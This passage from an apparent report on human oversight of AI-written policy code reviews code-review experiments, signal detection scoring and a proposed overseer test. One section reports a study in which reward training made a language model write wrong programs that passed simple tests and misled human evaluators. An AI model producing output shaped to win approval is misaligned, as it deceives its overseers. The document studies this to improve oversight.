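| Cause | What the overseer did | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Not looking | Skipped the battery rule or barely glanced at it | An eye tracker or screen recording shows little time on that rule |
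| Misreading | Thought the rule about people took priority | The overseer predicts that the robot will stop |
| Missing the conflict | Understood the rules but did not notice that they break the intent, perhaps because this state never came to mind | The overseer read the rule and predicts the right action, but still approved the policy |

The reason an overseer misses a problem matters because it affects which remedy would work. A shorter policy might get the overseer to look at every rule, and clearer code might prevent misreading. Neither would help much if the overseer understands each rule but never considers what happens when the battery is low and a person is nearby. Most review experiments record only what people reported, so their evidence about causes is usually indirect.

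### Looking for security flaws

Much of the data comes from security. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) cite an experiment by Edmundson and colleagues as evidence that reviewers are not very effective at finding security flaws. Thirty hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that did not exist, so some may have found more because they reported problems more readily rather than because they recognised flaws better.

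Braz and colleagues ran a larger online experiment with 146 participants, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Each reviewed about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays, and the researchers did not mention security. In one version, the code put user input directly into a database query, which lets an attacker insert commands (an SQL injection). In the other, it accepted a number from the user without checking its range, so a negative number gave the user an unintended benefit. After the first review, the researchers warned participants that the code contained a vulnerability and let those who had missed it try again.

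| Flaw | Found in the first review | Found only after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 13 (16%) | 15 (19%) |
| Unchecked number | 14 of 66 (21%) | 7 (11%) | 45 (68%) |

Both flaws occur because the code doesn't validate its input. But SQL injection is a well-known attack, and many participants said they found it because it was common or because they had seen it before. To find the other flaw, a reviewer had to ask what would happen if the number were negative.

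The people who found a flaw after the warning knew enough to find it, so they probably missed it at first because of what they were looking for. However, no comparison group reviewed the code again without a warning, so some of them may have found it simply because they read the code twice. It is less clear why 45 people never found the unchecked number. They most often blamed a lack of attention, a focus on other aspects of the code, or mistaking a different bug for the vulnerability. They gave these reasons after seeing the answer, when it is hard to remember what one had read or thought.

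The other bug, also planted by the researchers, was an ordinary logic error. In the first review, 76 of the 146 participants found it. In the second, when people were looking for a vulnerability, nobody did. Telling reviewers to look for one kind of problem may not help them find others.

### What a short instruction changes

A later experiment avoided the problem of the second reading by comparing separate groups. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (*Less is More*, 2022) had 150 participants review 160 lines of Java that registered users for a web service. The code contained two flaws. It wrote the user's unencrypted password to a log file if a database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. The researchers told some participants only to review the code, and mentioned their own interest in security to the rest.

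| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The instruction made a large difference. The checklists made no significant further difference, although both had items that pointed to the two flaws. The research magazine Horizons reports a University of Zurich study in which checklists did make the search for errors more efficient. Checklists may help more when reviewers have no other guidance about what to look for.

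Telling people to look for security problems does not teach them what MD5 is or make the code easier to read, so if the groups were otherwise alike, about half of the uninstructed reviewers who missed each flaw could have found it. We can't tell whether they skipped the relevant lines or read them correctly without thinking about security. The instruction could have helped in either case, by directing their attention to those lines or by giving them something to check the code against. The other half often lacked the necessary knowledge, at least according to participants who missed the MD5 flaw.

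Three uninstructed reviewers said finding the MD5 flaw was not their responsibility, and one of them assumed someone else would do a security assessment. An overseer might similarly assume that a simulator or formal proof has already dealt with any danger to people.

These results suggest asking the warehouse robot's overseer to check that the policy never moves the robot near a person, instead of just asking for a review. That only works for dangers somebody has already thought of. If the instruction mentions people but not fragile goods, the overseer may become less likely to notice that the robot drops parcels.

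### How a security hole differs from misaligned logic

Reviewers can recognise many security holes without knowing much about a program's purpose, because those holes are mistakes in almost any program. Protecting passwords with MD5, for example, is a bad idea whether the program sells books or holidays. An overseer can't find misaligned logic by searching for a list of known bad patterns, because whether the logic is wrong depends on what the policy is intended to do. A rule that sends a robot to its charger whenever the battery is low would be sensible in a warehouse that people never enter, but might not be in one where people work.

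Security holes also usually do harm only when somebody exploits them, so a reviewer has to imagine an attacker. Misaligned logic makes the policy do the wrong thing whenever the relevant state occurs, even without an attacker. Trials may reveal the fault if that state is common, which leaves the overseer to find faults that occur in rare states.

Success rates for well-known security flaws therefore probably overstate how often reviewers would find misaligned logic. The 21% success rate for the unchecked number may be a better guide, since reviewers had to think of an unusual case. But those reviewers had no specific intent to check the code against, so an overseer who knows that the robot must never move near people has an advantage over them.

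### A fault that contradicts its own documentation

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, used a fault that is much closer to misaligned logic. Part of a Java program set a discount according to a customer's membership level, and a comment directly above the code stated the intent. In plainer notation:

```
Intent:  customers at levels 2 to 4 get a 10% discount

if level > 2 and level < 5:
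    discount = 10%
```

A customer at level 2 gets no discount, so level 2 is a witness state. The function also resembles a policy, because it uses a few conditions to choose an output.

The 106 participants, mostly software developers, reviewed five files of 44 to 63 lines each. They did not know that the researchers had planted faults. The discount fault was in the first file for some participants and in the last file for the rest.

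| Fault | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong discount at level 2 | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The missing "break" made the program charge the wrong shipping cost for one country. Its position had no statistically significant effect on whether participants found it, perhaps because every neighbouring case ended with a "break" and participants could see the gap without checking what the code was meant to do. The position of the discount fault clearly mattered, but most participants thought it had not affected whether they found the fault.

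The researchers also recorded which files were on the screen. The first file was visible for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, so some people probably missed the discount fault because they gave its file less attention. File order does not explain why 22 of 56 people missed the fault when it was in the first file, just below a comment stating the intent. They may have taken "greater than 2" to include 2, or read the condition correctly without comparing it with the comment. Asking them what discount a level 2 customer would get could have helped distinguish these explanations.

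Reviewers outside experiments also pay more attention to what comes first. Bacchelli (2022) reports that in more than half of reviews, the reviewer started with the first file shown. In data from 138 open-source projects, Fregnan and colleagues found that later files received fewer comments, even after allowing for the size of the change and several other factors. But *Does Order Matter?* (2026) points out that comments show how active reviewers are, not how effective, so the experiment is better evidence about missed faults.

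File order could matter for any policy spread over several files. If the last file contains the line that sets "path_clear" to true when a delivery is late, an overseer may reach it after deciding that the policy is safe. An engineer could put the definitions of the inputs first.

### Larger changes and working memory

Reviewers also find a smaller share of the faults in larger changes. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli asked 50 people, nearly all professional developers, to review three changes to a text editor and look only for faults that made the program behave incorrectly. The first change showed 31 lines and contained three faults, the second showed 233 lines and contained ten, and the third showed 490 lines and contained nine.

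Reviewers found 59% of the faults in the small change and 35% in the large ones. Some faults are harder to find than others, so the researchers also compared faults of a single type, in which the code passed two values to a function in the wrong order. In the small change, 76% of reviewers found this fault. One of the large changes had two faults of this type, and between 32% and 40% of reviewers found each one, depending on the fault and when they reviewed that change.

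The small change always came first, so fatigue or boredom may have contributed. People also read the large changes faster, averaging about 7 seconds per visible line on the 233-line change and 3 on the 490-line one, compared with 16 on the small change. Much of the longest change was code that had only moved, which may need less attention, but these speeds suggest that people missed faults partly because they didn't look closely enough. Participants who took longer found more faults.

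Baum and colleagues also considered whether large code changes overloaded reviewers' working memory, which holds information while someone is using it. They measured working memory by having participants remember a series of letters while doing arithmetic between them. If overload were the main reason reviewers did worse on larger changes, those with lower scores should have been affected more. The researchers found no significant sign of this, but the sample was probably too small to rule it out.

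Working memory seemed to matter for faults that reviewers could find only by combining information from several places. Its correlation with the number of these faults found was 0.24, compared with about zero for other faults. In the 233-line change, reviewers found 21% of these faults and 41% of the others.

The robot's battery fault belongs in this group, because the battery rule and the rule about people each look sensible alone. An overseer can easily keep both in mind when the policy has four rules, but in a program like the 340-line rock-paper-scissors one, two rules that interact might be hundreds of lines apart. Baum and colleagues tested whether putting related parts of a change together would help, but their results were inconclusive.

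*The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes an eye-tracking experiment by Uwano and a later replication, in which people who spent longer on a first pass through the whole code found faults sooner. An overseer may also benefit from reading all the rules before studying any one of them. But these results are about how quickly people found faults, and those who took longer on the first pass may have been better reviewers anyway.

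### Judging programs that a language model wrote

Code from a language model can be harder to review than a colleague's if training has shaped it to pass human checks. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with ten students experienced in Python. The students read programming problems and a model's solutions, and had ten minutes to decide whether each solution was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests.

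The researchers wanted to see what happens when training rewards a model for human approval, but they had too few human verdicts on programs to train with. In a pilot study, people had mostly judged programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

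| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs that evaluators approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Wrong verdicts on all programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval rose by 14 percentage points, while the share of correct programs barely changed. Nine of the ten evaluators made more mistakes after the training, though with so few people the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for correctness, its wrong programs misled people far less often.

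Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity, so evaluators relied more on testing. Its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the original model's typically failed the first. Lack of effort therefore doesn't explain the missed errors, but the study can't show whether evaluators misread the code or didn't think of the input that would expose the fault.

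The model was small even for 2024, so these percentages are weak evidence about programs from current models. But the underlying problem could affect any policy search. If a search discards every policy that fails in common situations, the faulty policies that remain fail only in rare ones. An overseer who checks a few ordinary states will approve most of them, even though nobody designed them to deceive.

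In their 2026 experiments, Oertel et al. and Kaufman et al. also found that people miss many faults in code from language models. But Oertel et al. planted the faults themselves, so their study shows more about how well people knew the code than about how deceptive a model's own mistakes are.

### Reviewing with an AI critic

A second model can read the code first and point out possible faults. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues tested this at OpenAI with a critic based on GPT-4 (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). They paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT, then compared reviews by the critic, other contractors, and contractors working with the critic. The contractors typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

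The critic caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than contractors working alone. From reading the reviews, the researchers thought the main reason was that people made fewer comments, followed by their lack of specialist knowledge (for example, of a particular Python library) and the difficulty of the bugs. These impressions are weak evidence about causes. Reviewers who made few comments may have stopped looking too soon, and those who lacked specialist knowledge may have misread the code.

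Contractors who worked with the critic started from its comments, which they could edit, delete or add to. Their reviews covered serious problems more completely than those of contractors working alone, but no more so than the critic's own reviews. They also contained more trivial complaints and invented bugs than the reviews of contractors working alone, though fewer than the critic's. Contractors often deleted the critic's comments and less often added new ones. The contractors seem to have been more useful for removing false alarms than for finding problems the critic had missed.

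A current model would almost certainly find more bugs than that critic did, but it is less clear whether it would help a human reviewer find the important ones. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews from a language model. The reviews changed where the developers looked and increased the number of minor problems they found, but not the number of serious ones. They also did not save the developers time or make them more confident. A critic can therefore get people to look at more of the code while drawing their attention away from the most important part.

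Reviewers may also use a model's comments to support their own opinions. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) cites an analysis of 229 review comments in which people often used ChatGPT's suggestions as supporting evidence. The quality of that evidence depends on how well the model judges code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) examines how models judge whether code meets its stated requirements without running it, and reports systematic biases when the prompt also asks for explanations and fixes.

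A critic also needs to know what the engineer intended. Given only the robot's four rules, it has no particular reason to object to a robot that drives to its charger when the battery is low. If the engineer adds that the robot must never move near a person, a good model should easily find the conflict. But the engineer has to write that requirement down first, and the overseer could use it too.

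## Scoring an overseer's verdicts

Once somebody has written down what a policy should do, every verdict on it is either right or wrong. Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, can be a badly misleading score for an overseer when few policies are faulty. If 1% of policies are faulty, an overseer who approves every policy without reading it is right 99% of the time, while one who catches every faulty policy but rejects 2% of the sound ones is right about 98% of the time.

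### Hit rate and false-alarm rate

Accuracy lumps together faulty and sound policies, so it helps to count them separately:

```
hit rate (H)         = faulty policies rejected / all faulty policies
false-alarm rate (F) = sound policies rejected / all sound policies
```

Neither an overseer's hit rate nor their false-alarm rate means much without the other, because an overseer who rejects everything scores 100% on both and one who approves everything scores 0% on both.

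Suppose two overseers each judge 20 faulty and 20 sound policies:

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty policies rejected | 14 of 20 (70%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Sound policies rejected | 6 of 20 (30%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Accuracy | 70% | 67.5% |

A is slightly more accurate and catches far more faults, but also rejects six times as many sound policies, so A may just be more willing to reject. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two kinds of thing apart from the readiness to say "yes". Psychologists first used it to study perception, such as hearing a faint tone. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list medical diagnosis and industrial inspection among its later uses, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to people who monitor AI systems.

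### Sensitivity and the decision criterion

The theory assumes that reading a policy leaves the overseer with some degree of suspicion. Faulty policies arouse more suspicion on average, but some sound policies look odd and some faulty ones look fine. The overseer rejects a policy if their suspicion exceeds a threshold called the criterion.

If suspicion follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve for each kind of policy, and both curves have the same spread, the two rates are enough to calculate two measures:

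```
sensitivity:  d' = z(H) - z(F)
criterion:    c  = -[z(H) + z(F)] / 2
```

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.7) is 0.524. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance in standard deviations between the means of the two curves. It is 0 for someone who cannot tell faulty policies from sound ones. The criterion c is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means the overseer leans towards approval.

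```
A:  d' = 0.524 - (-0.524)  = 1.05     c = -(0.524 - 0.524) / 2  = 0
B:  d' = -0.253 - (-1.645) = 1.39     c = -(-0.253 - 1.645) / 2 = 0.95
```

By this measure B discriminates better than A, yet B still approves 60% of the faulty policies, twice as many as A, because of where B sets the threshold. If B kept the same sensitivity but moved to a criterion of 0, the hit rate would rise to 76% and the false-alarm rate to 24%, which is better than A on both counts. A can't improve as easily and would need training or clearer code.

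With only 40 verdicts each, the comparison is fragile. If B had rejected two sound policies instead of one, B's d′ would be 1.03, just below A's. The ranking also depends on the assumptions about the curves. A simpler score, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, puts A ahead by 40 points to 35. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the assumption of equal spread is often doubtful, and that researchers can test it only if participants give graded ratings instead of yes/no answers. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% is also a problem because its z is infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of policies before calculating each rate.

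Even so, using d′ and c together can prevent a wrong diagnosis. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. When the reviews given as evidence did not name the restaurant they described, adding a detailed account of how the recommendation had supposedly been checked lowered the models' accuracy from 80% to 70%. The models still caught almost every bad recommendation, but their false-alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%. Their d′ did not fall, while c moved from −0.94 to −1.59, so they had become more suspicious without getting worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones. With so few misses, d′ is hard to estimate precisely, but the hit and false-alarm rates support the same conclusion. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly argues that the usual measures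 in research on people who work with AI can hide a change in how much evidence people demand.

The programmers who judged assertions for Kaufman and Murali had trouble telling incorrect assertions from correct ones, and they also leaned towards approval. They rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions and 26% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6 and a c of about 0.3. These figures are rough because they combine people with different habits. Correcting the lean towards approval alone would not have helped much. At a criterion of 0, the programmers would have rejected about 62% of the incorrect assertions and 38% of the correct ones.

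### What a verdict is worth when faults are rare

In the test of A and B, half the policies were faulty. In use, the share may be much lower. If 1% of 10,000 policies are faulty and both overseers keep the same hit and false-alarm rates, these are the results:

| | A | B | Approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty policies approved | 30 | 60 | 100 |
| Sound policies rejected | 2,970 | 495 | 0 |
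| Share of approved policies that are faulty | 0.43% | 0.63% | 1% |
| Share of rejections that are justified | 2.3% | 7.5% | – |
| Accuracy | 70% | 94.5% | 99% |

Of the three overseers, those who let more faults through now have higher accuracy. B's approval lowers the chance that a policy is faulty only from 1% to 0.63%, so it is weak evidence that the policy is sound. Rejections are also weak evidence. An engineer who investigates A's rejections will check about 43 policies for each real fault, and may stop taking the rejections seriously.

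Overseer A approves 30 fewer faulty policies than B but rejects 2,475 more sound ones, so A is better only if approving a faulty policy is more than 82.5 times as bad as rejecting a sound one. That could easily be true for a robot that might injure someone, but it is unlikely for a program that plays rock-paper-scissors.

### Telling a find from a guess

Overseer A rejects 30% of sound policies, so some of A's 14 hits were probably lucky. To find out which, a researcher can ask A for a witness state, a specific state in which the policy acts against the intent. The researcher can then run the policy in that state to see what it does.

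An overseer can still answer correctly by luck. The warehouse robot's original policy breaks the intent in 6 of its 16 states, so a random pick will be right 37.5% of the time. Someone who has read the intent but not the code will do better. The intent is about people, so they would pick one of the eight states with a person nearby, and six of those (75%) are violations. Luck matters much less when a fault is rare. If a policy has ten yes/no inputs and fails in one state, a random guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it.

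For a policy like the robot's, the overseer should therefore also say what the policy does in the witness state and why. An overseer would find it hard to answer "The battery is low and a person is near, so the robot drives to the charger, because the battery rule comes first" without reading the rules. The reason also shows which fault the overseer found. An overseer who mentions only the exception for late deliveries has correctly rejected the policy, but a repair based on that answer would leave four bad states.

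Software can check the state and the action, but people (or a model whose judgements people have checked) have to score the reasons. Chen and colleagues counted a rejection as a "right-reason hit" if it named the requirement that the recommendation broke, and 98% of the models' hits met this test. They also had two people sort 103 of the models' reasons for rejecting good recommendations into four categories. The two agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

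Both scores are worth reporting. If A gave a valid state and reason for only nine of the 14 faulty policies A rejected, A's hit rate would still be 70%, but A would have found the fault in only 45% of all the faulty policies. The hit rate measures the share of faulty policies A kept out of use during the test, while the lower figure is a better guide to whether A understood them.

Asking overseers for reasons may also reveal verdicts they reached without one. In a think-aloud study by Kaufman and Murali, ten programmers relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of 50 verdicts. Seven of those 12 were wrong, compared with four of the other 38. Intuition may not have caused the mistakes, since people may rely on it when an assertion is hard to judge, but a verdict without a reason is probably still worth checking again.

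### Whether confidence means anything

An organisation could also ask overseers how sure they are of each verdict and recheck the ones they doubt. That works only if overseers tend to be less sure of the verdicts they get wrong. An overseer is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the verdicts they give with 80% confidence are right.

Suppose B was 90% confident in 20 of the 40 verdicts and got 14 right (70%), and was 60% confident in the other 20 and got 13 right (65%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 and 5 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each group, which is 12.5 points here.

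Good calibration does not imply skill. In a test where half the policies are faulty, someone who answers at random and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but their verdicts are useless. Confidence helps in deciding which verdicts to recheck only if it is lower when verdicts are wrong. Two of the models that Chen and colleagues tested differed greatly in how much their confidence dropped. Gemma-3-27b reported an average confidence of 91.3 out of 100 when it correctly accepted a recommendation and 75.6 when it wrongly rejected one. For Qwen3-next-80b, the figures were 94.9 and 94.4, which are too close to help in choosing what to recheck.

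Calibration also depends on how common faults are. In the test, 14 of A's 20 rejections were justified, so 70% confidence in each would be well calibrated. At a fault rate of 1%, that confidence would be far too high, because only 2.3% of A's rejections would be justified.

Researchers can correct some of this afterwards. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) asked people on a medical labelling platform for the probability that a white blood cell was a "blast", a type the researchers described as cancerous. They measured how far off the group's probabilities were on images with known answers, then used this to adjust the group's probabilities for other images. The adjustment improved both calibration and error rates.

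### Searchers miss rare targets more often

Research on visual search suggests that overseers may behave differently when faults are rare, contrary to the assumption behind the table for 10,000 policies. Since an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, psychologists have repeatedly found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rarer, with no other change to the task, can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%.

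Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted towards answering "no target" by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be exaggerated. The researchers also could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. Still, an effect this large is unlikely to be an artefact.

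Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports an experiment in which researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers during normal screening, but only 12% when six of them reviewed the same cases in a session where half the cases had cancer. Players of an airport-scanner game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

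If code review works the same way, a test in which half the policies are faulty will overstate the share of faulty policies that overseers catch in use, where faults are rare. If A's sensitivity stayed at 1.05 but the rarity of faults moved A's criterion from 0 to 0.95, A's hit rate would fall from 70% to 34%.

None of the experiments on code or formal rules described so far varied how common faults were, so the size of any such effect in code review is unknown. It may be smaller than in visual search, where people usually take seconds and some misses in the laboratory are slips that they notice as soon as they have answered. An overseer who spends an hour on a policy has more time to catch a slip.

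Feedback may matter more, since Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when people learned after every trial whether they were right, presumably because this kept reminding them how rare targets were. They also describe a recent experiment with blood cells in which rare targets made both novices and experts more reluctant to report a target, but only when they received feedback. Overseers often hear nothing about the policies they approve, which might protect them from this effect. But an overseer who has approved hundreds of policies without hearing of an accident may take the silence as feedback.

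Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. An overseer who has read dozens of sound policies in a week could easily miss a flawed one for the same reason.

One countermeasure is to mix known targets into the work. Epping and colleagues kept the share of blasts at 20% among the images people had to label, but raised it from 20% to 50% among extra images on which people received feedback. People then missed fewer blasts. An organisation could plant faults in an overseer's queue in the same way. However, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that people improved mostly at finding the kind of target used in the extra trials, so planting one kind of fault may do little to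 help overseers find other kinds.

### How many faulty policies a strong claim needs

Suppose an overseer judges 30 faulty policies and rejects them all. It is tempting to conclude that this person does not miss faults. But someone who misses 5% of faults would also have a perfect run of 30 about a fifth of the time. To find the highest miss rate m that is still plausible after n faulty policies without a miss, researchers usually look for the rate at which such a run would have a 5% chance:

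```
(1 - m)^n = 0.05     so     m = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)
```

If an overseer catches all 30 faulty policies in a test, the result rules out, at 95% confidence, only miss rates above 9.5%. Showing that the miss rate is at most 1% takes 299 faulty policies with no misses, or 473 with one miss.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended a quick version of this calculation to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The upper limit on the complication's rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so 300 cases without the complication give a limit of about 1%.

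These limits apply only to faults like those in the test. They also don't account for false alarms, so an overseer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. A claim about misses therefore also needs a false-alarm rate, measured on sound policies.

### Why 300 verdicts may not count as 300

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, meaning that the result of one does not help to predict another. A researcher could collect 300 verdicts by showing the same ten faulty policies to 30 people, but those verdicts would not be independent, because nearly everyone will find an obvious fault and miss a well-hidden one. In the extreme case, where either everyone or no one finds each fault, the 300 verdicts provide no more information about other faults than ten would. Even with no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate would then be 26% instead of 1%.

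Real data fall between independence and that extreme. Some incorrect assertions in Kaufman and Murali's experiment fooled nearly everyone, while others fooled few people. Repeated verdicts from the same person are also correlated. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people who searched some displays twice missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance.

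If one person gives all 300 verdicts, each on a different policy, the result may be a good estimate for that person but is weak evidence about other overseers, who may know more or have a different criterion. If several policies are variants of the same program, the person may also remember a fault from an earlier one. For example, an overseer who has noticed the robot's battery rule in one version will check for it in every later version.

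Statistical methods can allow for these links, but they cannot make up for a lack of variety. Kaufman and Murali used statistical models that let ability vary by participant and difficulty vary by item. Chen and colleagues had 4,551 verdicts but wisely based their margins of error on their 19 tasks, because running the same check three times often added very little. One AI model changed its verdict between runs in only 1% of cases.

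The same problem limits what an organisation gains from adding overseers. If three people each had B's hit rate of 40%, made independent errors and decided by majority vote, they would catch only 35% of faults, because each is more likely to miss a fault than to find it. Epping and colleagues found the same effect when people judged images of blood cells. When only 10% of the images showed blasts, individuals missed 51.1% of the blasts on average, and majority votes of seven people missed even more.

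A better rule for rare faults is to reject a policy if any of the three overseers objects. With independent errors, three overseers like B would then catch 78% of faults and reject 14% of sound policies, which beats A on both measures. But if all three overlook the same combination of a low battery and a nearby person, they will catch that fault no more often than one would alone.

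## Designing a test of overseers

None of the experiments described so far had people approve or reject a series of policy programs against a written intent. The protocol proposed below would do so. Most of its parts come from those experiments, but its sample sizes rest on assumptions that a pilot should check.

### Writing the intent and building pairs

The researchers first state in a few English sentences what each policy should do. For the warehouse robot, they might write, "The robot never moves while a person is within two metres. At other times, it recharges if its battery is low and otherwise delivers parcels." Without the second sentence, a policy that never moved the robot would count as sound.

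The researchers then turn the sentences into a table of acceptable actions for every state and never show it to the overseers. A second researcher independently makes a table from the same sentences. If the two tables differ on any state, the intent is ambiguous, and the researchers rewrite or discard it. They should expect to lose some material. Kaufman and Murali dropped 3 of their last 29 functions because of ambiguities. In *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of correct and flawed solutions by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), experts judged only 222 of 319 medical items reliable.

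The intent should describe limits and results rather than list rules in order. In Kaufman and Murali's think-aloud study, programmers did better on assertions they could compare clause by clause with the function's description. An overseer who could match each line of a policy to a line of the intent would never need to think about states.

For each intent, the researchers write a sound policy and a copy with one planted fault. A policy that reads five yes/no values and two whole numbers from 0 to 9 has 32 × 100 = 3,200 states, so a computer can compare its action in each state with the table. The sound policy must match the table in every state. The faulty one should differ from it in between 1% and 10% of states, so that an overseer is unlikely to name a witness state by luck. Policies with larger ranges of numbers need a formal proof instead. In both cases, the researchers should first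 try the checker on programs whose verdicts they already know, since even the rolling-mill audit contained a defect.

### Four types of fault

A quarter of the intents could get each of these types:

| Type of fault | Sound rule | Faulty rule |
|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | If carrying a parcel and the dock is free, drive to the dock | If carrying a parcel, drive to the dock |
| Wrong order of rules | The rule about people comes before the battery rule | The battery rule comes first |
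| Wrong threshold | If a person is within two metres, stop | If a person is within one metre, stop |
| Wrong quantity pursued | Fetch the parcel with the earliest deadline | Fetch the nearest parcel |

People make such mistakes by accident. *Understanding Trigger-Action Programs Through Novel Visualizations of Program Differences* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a smart home whose owner, Alice, wants the front door locked whenever she is asleep and whenever it is night. Her rules lock it when she falls asleep and when night begins. But if someone then tries to unlock it, the last rule keeps it locked only if both conditions hold, so the door can stay unlocked while she naps in the afternoon.

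### Eight versions of each policy

To find out which features of code matter, the researchers write every policy in eight versions that combine two lengths, two forms and two kinds of name:

- about 25 lines or about 50
- flat or nested
- informative names or neutral labels such as "input_3"

This is a factorial design, which includes every combination of the three features, so each verdict provides evidence about all of them. The computer confirms that all eight versions give the same action in every state. Even small programs can have different rules but behave identically, as two of Zhao and colleagues' corrected door programs do.

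The flat and nested versions need to be similar in length, unlike those in Lubo Argumedo's experiment. Software can lengthen a program by splitting a rule into cases. For example, "if carrying a parcel, drive to the dock" becomes one rule for late deliveries and another for punctual ones, both with the same action. This adds text without changing the policy's behaviour, so it measures only the effect of the extra text. Testing how overseers cope with policies that do more would require intents with more inputs.

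Every version comes with the same glossary, which explains what each input records. Without it, overseers who saw neutral labels could not tell whether a policy was sound. Testing misleading names would require a separate experiment, because the result would depend on whether overseers consulted the glossary.

### What overseers do and what researchers record

Overseers first learn the language and practise with feedback. For each policy, they then read the intent and judge two or three actions in given states, which shows whether they have understood the intent. They see the program only after this check.

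Overseers have up to eight minutes per policy. They can use pen and paper but can't run the code or use an AI assistant. The instructions tell them that some policies are sound and some are not, but not how many of each. They earn the same bonus for correctly approving a policy as for correctly rejecting one, and they learn their results only at the end. Kaufman and Murali found in a pilot that people lost attention after ten assertions, so 16 policies should be split into two sessions of eight.

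For every policy, the researchers record four things:

1. the verdict
2. the overseer's confidence that the verdict is right
3. for a rejection, a witness state and what the policy does in it
4. for a rejection, the reason that this breaks the intent

An overseer can reach the correct verdict for a mistaken reason, so two people who don't know which version the overseer saw can mark the reason. One of the tests in *FindTheFlaws* consists of arguments that reach the correct verdict on a program but misidentify what is wrong with it. Recchia and colleagues had a language model judge whether an explanation matched an expert's. Using a model this way could reduce the work of marking if people check a sample of its marks.

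After the last verdict, the researchers return to the faulty policies that the overseer approved. For each one, they show the overseer a witness state and ask what the policy does there, then whether that is acceptable. The answers help separate overseers who misread the code from those who never thought of the state. The researchers wait until the end because asking earlier would teach overseers which states to look for in later policies.

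The researchers should also publish their main measures before they collect data. These would be the false-alarm rate and the share of faulty policies that overseers reject with a valid witness state and reason. Kaufman and Murali published their measure in advance for the effect of comments, but not for the gap between correct and incorrect assertions.

### How large an effect the plan could detect

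| Part of the plan | Number |
|---|---|
| Written intents | 48 |
| Policies (one sound and one faulty per intent) | 96 |
| Programs (eight versions of each policy) | 768 |
| Overseers | 96 |
| Verdicts per overseer | 16 |
| Verdicts in total | 1,536 |
| Verdicts on faulty policies | 768 |

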